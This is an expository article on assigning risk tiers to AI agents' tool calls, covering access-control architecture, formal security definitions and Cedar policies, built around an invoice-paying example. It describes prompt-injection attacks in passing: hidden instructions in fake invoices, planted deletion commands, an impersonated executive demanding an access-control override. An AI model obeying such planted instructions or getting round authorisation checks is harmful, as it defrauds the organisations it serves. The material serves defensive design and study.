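# Formal risk tiers for the actions of AI agents when context can be manipulated

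## Agents, authorisation rules and risk tiers

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling software tools, for example to search a mailbox, query a database, send an email or pay a bill. Whether such an action is safe often depends on the situation. A payment of 300 euros to a company's regular paper supplier is routine, but the same amount sent to an account number that arrived by email an hour ago may be fraud. The bank receives a command of the same form in both cases. Organisations that deploy agents therefore sort actions into risk tiers. Some actions run unattended, some run and leave a notice, some wait for a person's approval, and some never run at all. Organisations can define these tiers in written rules that a program evaluates before each action. Such rules derive from access control, the branch of computer security concerned with who may do what to which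 resource.

### How a tool call reaches a decision

A company might use a purchasing assistant, an agent that reads incoming invoices and pays them. The agent's language model produces only text. After processing an invoice, the model writes a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments. For example, pay(320, NL-4471) requests a transfer of 320 euros to account NL-4471. The money moves only when other software executes the call, and that software can check the call first.

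Security engineers split an authorisation check into three parts. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines them. The policy enforcement point receives the request and carries out the decision. The policy decision point makes that decision by evaluating the rules. The policy information point retrieves the facts needed to evaluate the rules. For agents, the decision point is a policy engine, which is software outside the model that evaluates the rules for each tool call.

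*Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) sets out the sequence for a single tool call. The enforcement point intercepts the call, the decision point evaluates the policy, and the system logs the decision. If the policy denies the call, the caller receives an error. If the policy requires approval, the call goes to a person, and the caller also receives an error if that person refuses. Otherwise the tool runs, sometimes with altered arguments, and the system logs the outcome.

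The engine works from a description of the call and its surroundings. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) describes an engine whose input names the organisation, the caller's role and identity, the tool, the arguments, the destination and a few counters of recent calls. These facts come from different sources, and the model controls some of them. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, from Amazon's cloud-computing division AWS, gives an example policy that permits a bulk discount for a platinum customer who orders at least 50 items. The customer's status comes from an identity token that the model cannot alter, but the model writes the quantity as part of the tool call. Likewise, the purchasing assistant's model supplies the amount and the account number, while the company's supplier register shows whether the account belongs to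 a known supplier.

The enforcement point can sit in a wrapper around each tool inside the agent's own program, in a gateway in front of the tool server, in a proxy on the network path, or in a hook that a coding agent runs before every call. In all four positions, a rule binds only the calls that reach the engine. Shaw sent the same test cases through each position and found identical decisions wherever a position could carry the case, with one exception. The hook could not handle whole numbers of 2^53 or more, so it never consulted the engine about calls whose arguments contained one, even though the policy and the engine were both correct. Sessions set to fail closed refused these calls without a decision record, while sessions set to fail open did not stop them.

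### Rules over attributes

Older access-control systems grant or deny requests based on lists of named users or on roles such as "manager". Attribute-based access control (ABAC) instead uses rules about attributes, which are named facts with values, such as department = purchasing or amount = 320. Hu and colleagues define ABAC as granting or denying a request according to attributes of the subject (whoever makes the request), attributes of the object (whatever the request concerns), environment conditions (circumstances independent of both, such as the time of day or the current threat level), and policies written in terms of those attributes and conditions. Lists and roles are roughly special cases in which the only attribute is the user's identity or role. ABAC rules need not mention individuals, so a company can add a supplier by creating a record with the right attributes, without changing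 its payment rules.

Attributes capture only part of the context, which is everything beyond the tool call that bears on whether the action is acceptable. For example, if an invoice duplicates one from last week but no attribute records that, no rule can take it into account. Attributes can also be wrong. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out that the quality of an ABAC decision depends on trustworthy capture of its attributes. Without it, they write, the engine either refuses too much or relies on attributes "produced by the very model it governs".

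### Why the rules run outside the model

Prompt injection is the main obstacle to the simpler approach of putting the rules in the model's instructions and relying on the model to follow them. In a prompt injection, someone plants text in material an agent reads so that the agent acts for them. This can work because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and does not reliably separate them. Invoice fraudsters already exploit this. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that Sublime Security observed in October 2026, in which emails carried fake invoices for around 88,000 dollars and instructions for AI agents in text hidden from human readers.

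Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, measured how far instructions alone keep a model within its permissions. The experiment used a registry of 507 tools, each tagged with a domain such as payments or analytics, and 200 handwritten tasks that pushed an agent from one domain towards a tool from another. Some tasks named the forbidden operation, while others implied it, claimed special authority, or led up to it with a harmless first request. In one task, a supposed chief financial officer told an analytics agent to override the access controls and issue an urgent refund.

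Three models attempted every task under three conditions. In the first, the list included the tools of both domains and the models received no guidance. Qwen 2.5 7B chose a forbidden tool in 48.5% of tasks, Llama 3.1 8B in 66% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 68.5%. In the second, Uppala added a system prompt that listed the permitted tools by name and forbade all others, and the rates fell to 37%, 4% and 11.5% respectively. In the third, a proxy, a program between the agent and its tools, removed the forbidden tools from the list before the model received it, and the rate was zero for all three models. The proxy also checks every call again when the agent makes it.

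That zero follows from the design, since a model cannot select a tool that is missing from its list. Only the prompting figures measure how the models behave, and they need some discounting because the models are small or, by late 2026, old, and the set-up forced them to call a tool on every task. In a separate test, Uppala lifted that requirement and posed 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. Claude Haiku 4.5, restrained only by the prompt, made no tool call in 99% of them. It also completed fewer than a fifth of ordinary requests in that test, so the result may reflect a general tendency not to use tools.

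The proxy's guarantee depends on identifying each agent's role correctly. Each agent presents a signed token that states its role, and the proxy looks up which tags that role may use. Uppala assumes that the token issuer is trustworthy and that nobody has tampered with the tool registry. Someone who stole the signing key could issue an analytics agent a token for the payments role, and the proxy would then correctly apply the payments rule to an agent that should not have that role.

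Newer models resist attack much better, though not completely. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) replayed 4,371 attacks that people had written to trick a payment agent in a public contest. The attacks were run against 14 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. On the contest levels where the policy permitted some recipients and forbade others, the models alone sent money to a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs, or about one in 550. With a deterministic check between the model and the payment tool, this happened in 0 of 69,297 runs, while 25,370 payments still went through. Uchibeke's company makes the check and the bank was simulated, but the outcome is a count of executed transfers, which required no judgement. The outcome is also narrow, because although the check could establish that a recipient was on the permitted list, Uchibeke does not try to judge whether the payments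 to permitted recipients were legitimate.

The model's own training still has value. Surapani and colleagues treat it as a first filter that reduces the number of bad proposals, and treat the external check as the authority. Commercial products now divide the work the same way. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a policy engine that runs outside the agent's code and evaluates each request at a gateway, using rules written in Cedar, AWS's open-source policy language.

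### Risk tiers

Access control traditionally either permits or denies an action, but an agent with authority to spend money creates many cases that fit neither outcome. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a third outcome, review, for actions that are lawful but consequential. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, describes a working engine that can allow an action, deny it or require approval. Sending every action to a person would remove most of the benefit of having an agent. It may also be unsafe, because people who face a long queue of requests start to approve them mechanically.

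A risk tier is one of an ordered set of treatments for an action. With four treatments, the order from mildest to strictest is:

run < run and notify < wait for human approval < refuse

Assigning tiers then means specifying a function T(c, x) that takes a tool call c and a context x and returns one of the four treatments. The context has to be an input because a function of the call alone would always put pay(300, NL-4471) in the same tier, even after criminals had taken over that account.

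A policy engine cannot compute T(c, x) directly, because it never has the whole context x. Its information sources give it a record of attributes, a(x), and it computes P(c, a(x)) from the call c and that record. The company wants the result to equal T(c, x), or at least never to be milder.

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends sorting agent actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. "Autonomous" actions are low-risk and reversible, so they simply run. "Notify" actions carry medium risk and proceed with the operator's awareness. "Approve" actions are high-risk or irreversible and need explicit human consent. AWS advises customers to encode these tiers as Cedar policies, so that the gateway enforces them before the agent can act. It also advises them to set a time limit on each approval, after which the request goes to a second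 reviewer or the system falls back to a safe default. None of the tiers prohibits actions outright, but the gateway blocks any call that no policy permits.

### Four rules for paying invoices

The purchasing assistant's dangerous tool is pay(amount, account), with amounts in euros. Suppose the company writes these rules for it:

| Rule | Condition | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | The payee is known and the amount is at most 500 | Run |
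| R2 | The payee is known, the amount is at most 5,000 and a manager has approved the payment | Run and notify |
| R3 | The payee carries a fraud flag | Refuse |
| R4 | The assistant is working in a test environment | Run |

If no rule applies, the call waits for a person. If several apply, the strictest tier wins.

The engine reads the amount and the account number from the tool call. It looks up the account in the supplier register to see whether the payee is known, and in a fraud list to see whether the account has been flagged. An approval system holds the manager's decision. A configuration setting shows whether the assistant is working with the real bank or a test copy.

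Three calls in the real environment show how the rules apply when no manager has approved the payment. The first, pay(320, NL-4471), goes to a known supplier without a fraud flag. Only R1 applies, so the payment runs. The second, pay(4200, DE-9038), also goes to a known supplier without a flag, but the amount is too high for R1 and R2 requires approval. No rule applies, so the call waits for a person. If a manager recorded an approval, R2 would apply and the same call would run with a notice. The third, pay(320, FR-2256), goes to a supplier that is in the register but has since acquired a fraud flag. R1 gives "run" and R3 gives "refuse". The stricter tier takes precedence, so the payment is refused.

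Even these four rules, few enough to work through by hand, produce an odd result. If a manager approves the 320-euro payment to NL-4471, both R1 and R2 apply and the payment triggers a notice, whereas without approval it would have run silently. The company may or may not have intended this. With hundreds of rules, nobody will find such cases by reading. One question is therefore whether we can prove that the rules assign the intended tier for every combination of tool call and attributes.

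The other question is whether the attributes the rules use are true, and who can change them. R4 depends on a single fact. If the configuration setting is "test" while the assistant is working with the real bank, a payment of any size runs at once to any account that has no fraud flag. Under R2, a forged approval would release up to 5,000 euros. A proof about the rules would remain valid in both cases, because the engine would have applied them as written.

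## What the risk of an action depends on

Risk is not one of the attributes in the four invoice rules. The company relies on those attributes to indicate how dangerous a payment is, and how far it can rely on them depends on what makes an action risky.

### Risk and tiers

The risk of an action depends on how likely it is to go wrong and how much harm it would do if it did. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calculates the expected loss from a tool call by multiplying the probability that the call is wrong by the consequence of a wrong call, rated from 0 to 1. The paper compares a read-only search with an irreversible transfer, each with a 20% chance of error. If we set the consequence at 0.05 for the search and 0.9 for the transfer, the expected losses are 0.01 and 0.18. A check based only on the chance of error would treat the two calls alike.

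A tier is a decision that the policy engine computes from a description of the call. Two calls with the same description get the same tier, whatever their risks. Suppose the paper supplier sends two invoices for 450 euros each, one for paper that reached the warehouse and one for a delivery that never came. Both lead to the call pay(450, NL-4471), with a known payee, no fraud flag and no approval. R1 applies to both calls, so both run, and the second loses 450 euros. An attribute for goods received would distinguish these two calls, but other pairs would still differ in ways that no attribute records.

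Zhang, Shen and colleagues simulated how much it helps to consider an error's consequences as well as its probability. Each method had the same choice of interventions and the same computing budget. When the controller ranked calls by probability of failure alone, 14.75% of task runs contained at least one seriously harmful error. Ranking by probability times consequence cut this to 5.82%. Their own method, which also weighs the resources each intervention uses, reached 7.02% and sent 8.7% of actions to a person instead of 12.6%. These figures compare ways of allocating scrutiny under assumptions about how well each intervention works, for example that human approval removes 96% of errors. Real reviewers may do much worse.

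### What a tier may need to take into account

Reversibility affects both how much harm an action can do and which intervention suits it. Zhang, Shen and colleagues sort calls into read-only, reversible, compensable and irreversible. A trial run in an isolated copy suits a reversible edit, but it cannot undo a payment that has left the bank. When they restricted their method to extra verification, it could no longer match the intervention to the type of call, and the share of runs with serious harm rose from 7.02% to 15.53%.

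The size and reach of a tool call's effects often depend on its arguments. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) assigns calls to tiers R0 to R3 by reversibility and "blast radius", meaning how much a call can affect. Calls to the same tool can therefore fall into different tiers. For example, a delete command may delete three records with a narrow filter and all of them without it.

The risk also depends on who asked for the action and why. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) gives the example of deleting an email. Whether this is appropriate depends on what the email contains, whether the user wanted to clear out rubbish or erase sensitive messages, and whether the account is for work or private use. The tool call may show which account it is, but it shows none of the rest.

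Finally, earlier events can change the risk of a call. If the assistant has already paid the invoice, for example, another call to pay it would be a duplicate payment. The history may also contain an approval, a failed check or a running total that the next payment would push over a limit.

### The execution context

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, turn such considerations into a formal definition. The execution context at step t of a task is

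C_t = (p, Tr, M, E, S_auth, G)

It is one proposal for what the context x in T(c, x) has to contain.

| Component | Meaning | For the purchasing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| p | The user's prompt, which starts the task | "Pay this week's invoices" |
| Tr | The trajectory, meaning all earlier actions and what each returned | Invoices opened, suppliers looked up, payments made |
| M | Memory that persists between tasks, including system prompts | Standing instructions, notes on suppliers |
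| E | The current state of external systems | The supplier register, the bank balance, open orders |
| S_auth | The sources that count as authenticated at this moment | The clerk who is logged in, the register |
| G | A graph of which source may access or influence which other | The clerk may use the purchasing account but not payroll |

The invoice rules use only a small part of this. The payee's status, the fraud flag and the approval all come from E. The decision does not depend on the clerk's request or the steps that led to the payment.

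According to Siu and colleagues, an action is secure in its context if it has four properties:

- **Task alignment:** the user's objective is permissible, and the agent's conduct so far serves it.
- **Action alignment:** the proposed call itself serves that objective.
- **Source authorisation:** the instructions that led to the call came from authenticated sources.
- **Data isolation:** the information in the call may flow from where it originated to where the call sends it.

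To check these properties, an engine would need facts that no system records directly. Siu and colleagues therefore define five oracle functions. An oracle in this sense is an idealised function that always returns the right answer, and it specifies what a real mechanism would have to approximate. With c for the proposed tool call, the five are:

- H_p(p) gives o₀, the objective expressed in the user's prompt.
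- H_Tr(Tr, o₀) is 1 if the trajectory serves that objective and 0 otherwise.
- H_a(c, Tr, o₀) is 1 if the call serves it and 0 otherwise.
- I gives the inputs that acted as instructions and led the model to propose c. It takes the call, the model, the memory, the prompt and the trajectory.
- L(x) gives the sources of an input x.

Siu and colleagues do not claim that anyone can compute these functions. Finding which inputs caused a model's action is an unsolved problem in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Tracing sources would require following information through a neural network. Another language model can judge whether an action serves an objective, but its judgments may be inconsistent, especially under attack.

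They then combine the properties into one test. O is the set of permissible objectives, and R is the set of permissions in G. A call is secure exactly when all of these hold:

- o₀ ∈ O and H_Tr(Tr, o₀) = 1
- H_a(c, Tr, o₀) = 1
- for every instruction x that led to the call and every source s in L(x), either s ∈ S_auth or H_a(c, Tr, o₀) = 1
- for every source s of the data in the call and every destination s′, (s, s′) ∈ R

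The "either … or" lets a user tell an agent to follow outside material. For example, a cooking assistant told to follow a recipe from a website should be able to act on it. As written, however, the condition on sources never blocks anything, because the test already requires H_a(c, Tr, o₀) = 1, so the second alternative holds whenever the condition could matter.

This conflicts with an example that Siu and colleagues give. A recipe page contains the text "use payment method ending in 9876", and an agent ordering ingredients obeys it. They classify this as a violation because only the user should choose the payment method, yet they state that both alignment properties hold. The purchase therefore passes their combined test unless data isolation fails.

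This case arises with every invoice the purchasing assistant handles. The sender is an outside party, the invoice names an account, and paying it serves the task. A forged invoice with a new account number has the same features. One fix would be to stop applying the exception to arguments that select something sensitive. The amount could still come from the invoice, but the account number would have to come from the supplier register.

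### The same deletion in two contexts

*Position* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026), a shorter paper from the same group, applies the four properties to the command "Delete file with ID '13'". In the legitimate case, the file's owner asks the agent to delete it. The owner is an authenticated source, deletion is the authorised objective, the call serves that objective, and no information crosses a forbidden boundary.

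In the attack, the agent opens an untrusted document that contains the same command and obeys it. Source authorisation fails because the instruction came from the document. Task alignment fails because nobody authorised to set objectives had asked for the deletion. Action alignment passes because this paper compares each call with the objective the agent is currently pursuing, and deleting the file serves the attacker's objective. The earlier framework compares the call with the user's original objective, so action alignment would also fail there if the user had asked for a summary of the document.

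A rule based on ordinary attributes could easily fail to distinguish the two cases. The tool, the argument and the file are identical, and if the agent is working in the owner's session both times, so is the "user" attribute. The engine would need information about where the instruction came from, not just whose account the agent is using.

Such pairs are common. One of the paper's authors wrote a plausible legitimate scenario for each of the 45 injection tasks in AgentDojo and WASP, two test suites for prompt injection. For example, one AgentDojo attack changes the recipient of a recurring payment, which people also do when a landlord or utility changes its billing. The exercise relies on one person's judgment of what is plausible and didn't measure how often users make such requests, but it does show that forbidding these actions outright would block legitimate work in all 45 cases.

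### Fixed tiers and rules over attributes

The simplest way to assign tiers is to give each type of action a fixed one. In *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026), annotators label each tool from L1 (safe) to L5 (critical) using only its name and description. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) gives each tool a low, medium or high risk level and adds a list of authorisation facts that must be present before the agent can see a risky tool. A purely fixed tier uses no context, so nobody can change it by falsifying context, but it also puts a payment of 3 euros in the same tier as a payment of 300,000 euros when both use the same tool.

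Tsai and Bagdasarian tested how fixed policies affect an agent's ability to complete 20 file and email tasks. The agent used Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model. It completed 14.0 tasks on average without any policy, and none under a fixed policy that prohibited all changes, because every task required writing something. Under a fixed policy that prohibited only deletion, it completed 12.2, but the policy failed to stop inappropriate actions. The agent completed 12.0 tasks when a language model wrote new rules for each task from the user's request and other trusted information, and ordinary software enforced them.

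The test also included a planted email asking for messages about urgent security problems to be forwarded. The task-specific rules blocked the forwarding except when the user had told the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. The test was small and used handmade tasks, and its security result concerns only one planted message. It still illustrates a drawback of fixed tiers, which would treat the forwarding the same way in every task even though it was right in only one.

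Rules over attributes, such as R1 to R4, can make these distinctions if the necessary facts are available. The instructions developers write for coding agents are some evidence of which facts people want rules to use. Developers put these instructions in text files, usually named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, and many of the instructions restrict what the agent may do.

For *FAVA*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected such files from public GitHub repositories of AI-agent projects active in 2026. They excluded stubs and projects with fake popularity ratings, then extracted and classified the statements about permissions. Of the repositories, 90% had rules about order, such as "do not commit before running tests", and over 40% had nested or conditional rules, such as allowing internet access only for queries to an official interface. The researchers do not report how many repositories they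 studied, so the precision of these percentages is unknown.

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar study of 64 repositories, whose 84 instruction files contained 2,116 statements. A language-model pipeline labelled the statements, and people checked a sample of 100. Of the statements, 1,361 were rules telling the agent to do or avoid something. Only 16% of these rules depended on several events, such as their order, but 81% of repositories had at least one such rule. A policy language with no memory of earlier events could therefore express most of the rules that depend on a single event, but in most projects it could not express at least one rule.

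Many rules also leave out facts that an engine needs. Zheng and colleagues judged that software could in principle observe compliance with 1,127 of the rules. Of these, 26.4% named every command, path or pattern. Another 64.2% required knowledge of the project, such as which command runs "the full test suite". The remaining 9.4% depended on the current task, for example whether someone had given approval.

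Ready-made controls cover even less. In *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, Yan (2026) compared security rules from 481 CLAUDE.md files with the built-in controls of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Between about 4% and 16% of the rules had a matching control, depending on how close the match had to be. A permission setting can block the exact command "rails credentials", but no setting can enforce "never commit secrets or tokens", because the controls match commands and file paths, not the contents of a commit. Yan did not count custom checks that a team programs, so a policy engine with more attributes could enforce more of these rules. All three studies concern software development, and rules for payments may have a different mix.

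### Scores and thresholds

The third method calculates a number and compares it with a threshold. In computer security, this is called risk-adaptive access control. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 2004 report by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government.

Fuzzy Multi-Level Security, a model from 2007, estimates risk from the probability of an unauthorised disclosure and the value of the information, according to *Adaptive Authorization as a Second Line of Defense* (2026). *Situational Awareness based Risk-Adapatable Access Control in Enterprise Networks* (2017) describes graded levels between "allow" and "deny" in the 2007 work, each with its own countermeasure, which makes them an early form of risk tiers. Later accounts also weigh operational need, which can outweigh risk when appropriate in *Adaptive Security and Trust Management for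 Autonomous Messaging Systems* (2022). Du and colleagues note that few organisations adopted these approaches, perhaps because roles and access lists worked well enough for human users.

RATION, their system for AI agents, keeps several quantities separate instead of adding them into one score. It counts an agent's tool calls, its calls that change data or contact third parties, and the tokens (units of text) that its model uses. If Q is the total so far for one tool-call count and q is what the proposed call would add, the system intervenes when

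Q + q > τ

The threshold τ is the 95th percentile of that quantity in earlier harmless runs of similar tasks. When a call would exceed τ, the system holds the call and asks the agent to reconsider. It then multiplies τ by 1.5, so after three interventions the threshold is about 3.4 times its original value. The system also blocks a call outright if the call uses a tool that isn't on a list of those used in similar tasks, or if it breaks a limit that a language model extracted from the user's request, such as a permitted recipient or a maximum amount.

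Du and colleagues tested RATION on four sets of prompt-injection attacks:

| Test set | Attacks that succeeded without a defence | With RATION |
|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% | 16.5% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% | 1.4% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| ASB | 46.8% | 0.0% |

Under attack, the agents also completed more of their users' tasks with the defence than without it, for example 69.1% instead of 65.7% on DTap. Most of the protection came from the ordinary rules. On AgentDyn, limits taken from the user's request cut successful attacks from 53.7% to 9.1%. The tool list cut them to 5.9%, and the thresholds on behaviour to 1.4%. In the telecom part of DTap, the thresholds prevented no additional attacks, although the agent completed slightly more tasks with them.

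This is to be expected, because the quantities RATION counts measure how unusual a run is, and an unusual run need not be harmful. A single payment of 320 euros to a criminal's account takes one tool call and little text, so it would stay below all three thresholds. A limit on recipients would stop it.

Fleming, Kundu and Kompella (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems*, propose to score harm more directly. In their design, each tool s has a fixed risk score ρ(s). When an agent proposes a task, a language model lists the tools it needs and calculates a composite risk

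R = f({ρ(s)})

where f may be the maximum or a weighted sum. The model also estimates v, its own uncertainty about the plan, from 0 to 1. The task goes to a person if R exceeds one threshold or v exceeds another. Otherwise the agent receives permissions for the task.

They work through two cases with thresholds of 8.0 for risk and 0.6 for uncertainty. In the first, an agent wants to isolate a compromised database by changing firewall rules (risk 9.5) and restore a backup (7.0). If f is the maximum, the risk R is 9.5. The uncertainty v is 0.75, so a security analyst has to approve. In the second, an agent wants to read sales leads (3.0) and post a count to a chat channel (2.0). R is 3.0 and v is 0.10, so the task proceeds.

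Fleming and colleagues report no experiments, so there is no evidence yet that v is high when the model is wrong. The design also shares a weakness with fixed tiers. Because ρ depends on the tool, not its arguments, a task that pays 3 euros gets the same risk score as one that pays 300,000.

### Sums and maxima

The formula used to combine risk factors can determine the resulting rating. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) proposes a weighted sum for rating whole AI systems. It scores four factors from 1 to 3: autonomy, reversibility, blast radius and how quickly the system's policy changes. The weights add up to one, and a total of 2.5 or more triggers mandatory controls.

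Suppose the company scored payments in the same way, with equal weights and a threshold of 2.5 for human approval. The call pay(320, FR-2256), to the known supplier with the fraud flag, might score as follows:

| Factor | Score |
|---|---|
| Amount | 1 |
| Number of payees affected | 1 |
| Novelty of the payee | 1 |
| Evidence of fraud | 3 |

The weighted sum is (1 + 1 + 1 + 3) / 4 = 1.5, so the payment runs. Even if the other three scores were 2, the sum would be only 2.25. If evidence of fraud had weight w and the other factors stayed at 1, the sum would be 1 + 2w, which reaches 2.5 only when w is at least 0.75, leaving little weight for the other factors. Using the maximum score instead gives 3 in all of these cases, so the payment waits for a person.

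*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) also bases the tier on the worst scores. Its example of a tool-using agent averages only 2.08 but falls in the high-risk tier because it scores 3 on two dimensions. The invoice rules similarly use the strictest applicable tier, so R3 overrides R1.

Using the maximum score also has drawbacks. If the company added reversibility as a factor and scored every bank transfer 3, all payments would wait for approval. A payment scored 2, 1, 1, 1 would also get the same result as one scored 2, 2, 2, 2, even though the second raises concern on every factor. The maximum works best when each factor can justify the stricter tier on its own, as a fraud flag does.

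### The objection to fixed categories

In *Towards Adaptive Categories*, Engin and Hand (2025) doubt that fixed categories are suitable for regulating whole AI systems. The same language model may summarise articles one moment and support clinical decisions the next. A credit-scoring tool classed as "decision support" can become the real decision-maker if its human reviewers stop disagreeing with it. They propose measuring systems along continuous dimensions (how much authority a system has, how independently it works and who is accountable) and adjusting the thresholds as evidence accumulates.

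Their objection also applies to tool calls, because any sharp boundary on a continuous quantity treats some nearly identical cases differently. If payments above 500 euros need a manager's approval, a payment of 501 euros to a known supplier has to wait while one of 500 euros goes through, although the risks are practically equal.

But enforcement needs a discrete decision. A gateway can either send a payment or hold it, even when the risk is intermediate. Engin and Hand accept that categories "remain essential for decision-making". In one of their examples, doctors measure body mass index on a continuous scale but use 25 and 30 as the boundaries for "overweight" and "obese". *MI9* (2025) also calculates a continuous index for an agent and divides it at 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 into four tiers of oversight.

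Continuous measurement therefore leaves the tiers in place and makes their boundaries easier to revise. Engin and Hand warn that revising the boundaries too often creates uncertainty for the people who must comply. A revision also changes the policy that formal verification has to cover. If the company raises the limit in R1 from 500 to 800 euros, a proof that depended on the old limit no longer applies.

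## Writing tiers as policy rules and proving properties of them

Redoing a proof whenever a limit changes is easy if a program can do it in under a second. For that, the rules must be written in a language that gives every expression one exact meaning. The main standard for attribute-based rules originally lacked this precision.

### XACML and early verification

The industry consortium OASIS defines XACML in *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), which includes later corrections to version 3.0.

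The smallest unit in XACML is a rule, which has an effect (permit or deny), a target and a condition. The target is a combination of simple matches, such as action = pay, and determines whether the rule concerns the request. The condition adds tests, for example that the payee is known and the amount is at most 500. A policy groups rules under a target of its own, and a policy set groups policies or other policy sets. A company could put one policy for payments and another for email into a company-wide policy set. This forms a tree, and at each level above the rules a combining algorithm merges the results from below.

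Evaluating a policy gives one of four results: permit, deny, not applicable (nothing in the policy matches the request), or indeterminate (an error prevented a decision).

The standard defines all this in English prose. In *The Logic of XACML*, Ramli, Nielson and Nielson (2011) objected that this leads to misinterpretation and ambiguity, and restated the evaluation as equations. They also found that two earlier formal versions gave different results from the standard in some cases. A valid proof based on such a version could therefore be wrong about what an XACML engine does.

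*Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) had already introduced Margrave, a tool that verifies XACML policies automatically. Margrave turns a policy into a decision diagram, a kind of flowchart in which each node tests whether an attribute has a particular value, such as role = student, and each path ends in a decision. To check that no student can assign grades, Margrave looks for a path to "permit" on which the role is student and the action is assign. The diagram can grow exponentially with the number of tests, but it usually stays much smaller because Margrave merges identical parts and drops irrelevant tests. In the paper's main example, no check took more than 10 milliseconds.

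That example is a university policy under which students may receive external grades and faculty may assign them. Margrave found a way for a student to assign one. An XACML attribute can hold several values, so a student could ask to receive and assign a grade in a single request, and the policy would allow both actions because it allowed the first. After the researchers excluded such requests, Margrave found that a person who was both a student and a faculty member could still assign a grade. The property held once they added the assumption that nobody has both roles, so the proof depends on the university keeping the roles separate.

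Margrave can also compare two versions of a policy and list every request whose decision changed. This change-impact analysis works even when nobody has specified a property to check. When the researchers added teaching assistants and carelessly gave them the same rights as faculty, the analysis found eight changes that granted access. Four involved external grades, which teaching assistants should not be able to assign. A later thesis, *Margrave*, describes an improved version that returns a complete collection of the scenarios matching a query.

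Margrave, the 2005 tool, did not handle complex conditions or different types of data. It would treat "amount at most 500" and "amount at most 5,000" in the invoice rules as two unrelated yes-or-no facts, so it could report an impossible counterexample in which the first is true and the second is false.

Other researchers translated policies into logical formulas and analysed them with general-purpose solvers. A SAT solver decides whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a formula. An SMT solver does the same for formulas that also contain numbers, strings or sets, so it can determine that every amount up to 500 is also below 5,000. AWS uses this method in Zelkova, a tool that analyses access policies for its cloud services. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) reports that Zelkova runs a billion times a day.

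### How Cedar works

Cedar's designers chose its features with such analysis in mind. A Cedar request has four parts: the principal (who is asking), the action, the resource (what the action concerns) and the context. Cedar's "context" is only a record of facts supplied with the request, so it is much narrower than the full context x of an action.

Cedar uses the word "policy" for a single rule. Each policy either permits or forbids. Its scope limits the principals, actions and resources it covers, and it can have further conditions introduced by "when" or "unless". Cedar's guide to authorisation gives the procedure for combining them:

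1. If the request satisfies any forbid policy, the decision is Deny.
2. Otherwise, if it satisfies any permit policy, the decision is Allow.
3. Otherwise, the decision is Deny.

A forgotten permit policy therefore blocks an action, while a forgotten forbid policy can let one through. The engine also skips any policy whose evaluation causes an error, as can happen when an attribute is missing.

A schema lists the types of principals and resources, their attributes, and the facts that accompany each action. Before a policy goes into use, a validator can check it against the schema and reject it if it misspells an attribute name or compares an amount with text.

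*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) explains what its policy language leaves out to make policies analysable. The language has no general loops, because no algorithm can answer every question about programs with unrestricted loops. Policies cannot change data or affect each other, and they can multiply a number by a constant but not by another variable. With these restrictions, every policy that passes the validator translates into a decidable logic, meaning that some procedure always finishes with the correct answer.

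These restrictions rule out some useful policies. For example, Cedar keeps no record of earlier requests, so a weekly spending limit needs another program to maintain the running total and supply it as an attribute.

### The invoice tiers in Cedar

The schema for the purchasing assistant, written in the notation of Cedar's *Human-readable schema format*, could look like this, with amounts in whole euros:

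```
entity Assistant;
entity Account { known: Bool, fraudFlag: Bool };

action payRun, payNotify, payReview appliesTo {
  principal: Assistant,
  resource: Account,
  context: {
    amount: Long,
    managerApproved: Bool,
    testEnvironment: Bool
  }
};
```

Cedar returns only Allow or Deny, so one query cannot distinguish four tiers. The schema therefore splits the payment into three actions: payRun (run silently), payNotify (run with a notice) and payReview (run once a person approves). For each payment, the gateway queries these actions in that order, and the first Allow determines the tier. If Cedar denies all three, the gateway refuses the payment.

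The four rules and the default then become six policies:

```
// R1: small payments to known payees run
permit (principal, action == Action::"payRun", resource)
when { resource.known && context.amount <= 500 };

// R4: payments in a test environment run
permit (principal, action == Action::"payRun", resource)
when { context.testEnvironment };

// R2: larger approved payments run with a notice
permit (principal, action == Action::"payNotify", resource)
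when { resource.known && context.amount <= 5000
       && context.managerApproved };

// R2 is stricter than R1 and R4, so these never run silently
forbid (principal, action == Action::"payRun", resource)
when { resource.known && context.amount <= 5000
       && context.managerApproved };

// Default: anything else can wait for a person
permit (principal, action == Action::"payReview", resource);

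// R3: refuse payments to flagged payees
forbid (principal, action, resource)
when { resource.fraudFlag };
```

R2 needs two policies because the strictest applicable tier wins. Without the first forbid policy, an approved payment of 320 euros would satisfy R1 and run silently. With Cedar's procedure for combining policies, the familiar calls get the same tiers as before:

| Call | payRun | payNotify | payReview | Tier |
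|---|---|---|---|---|
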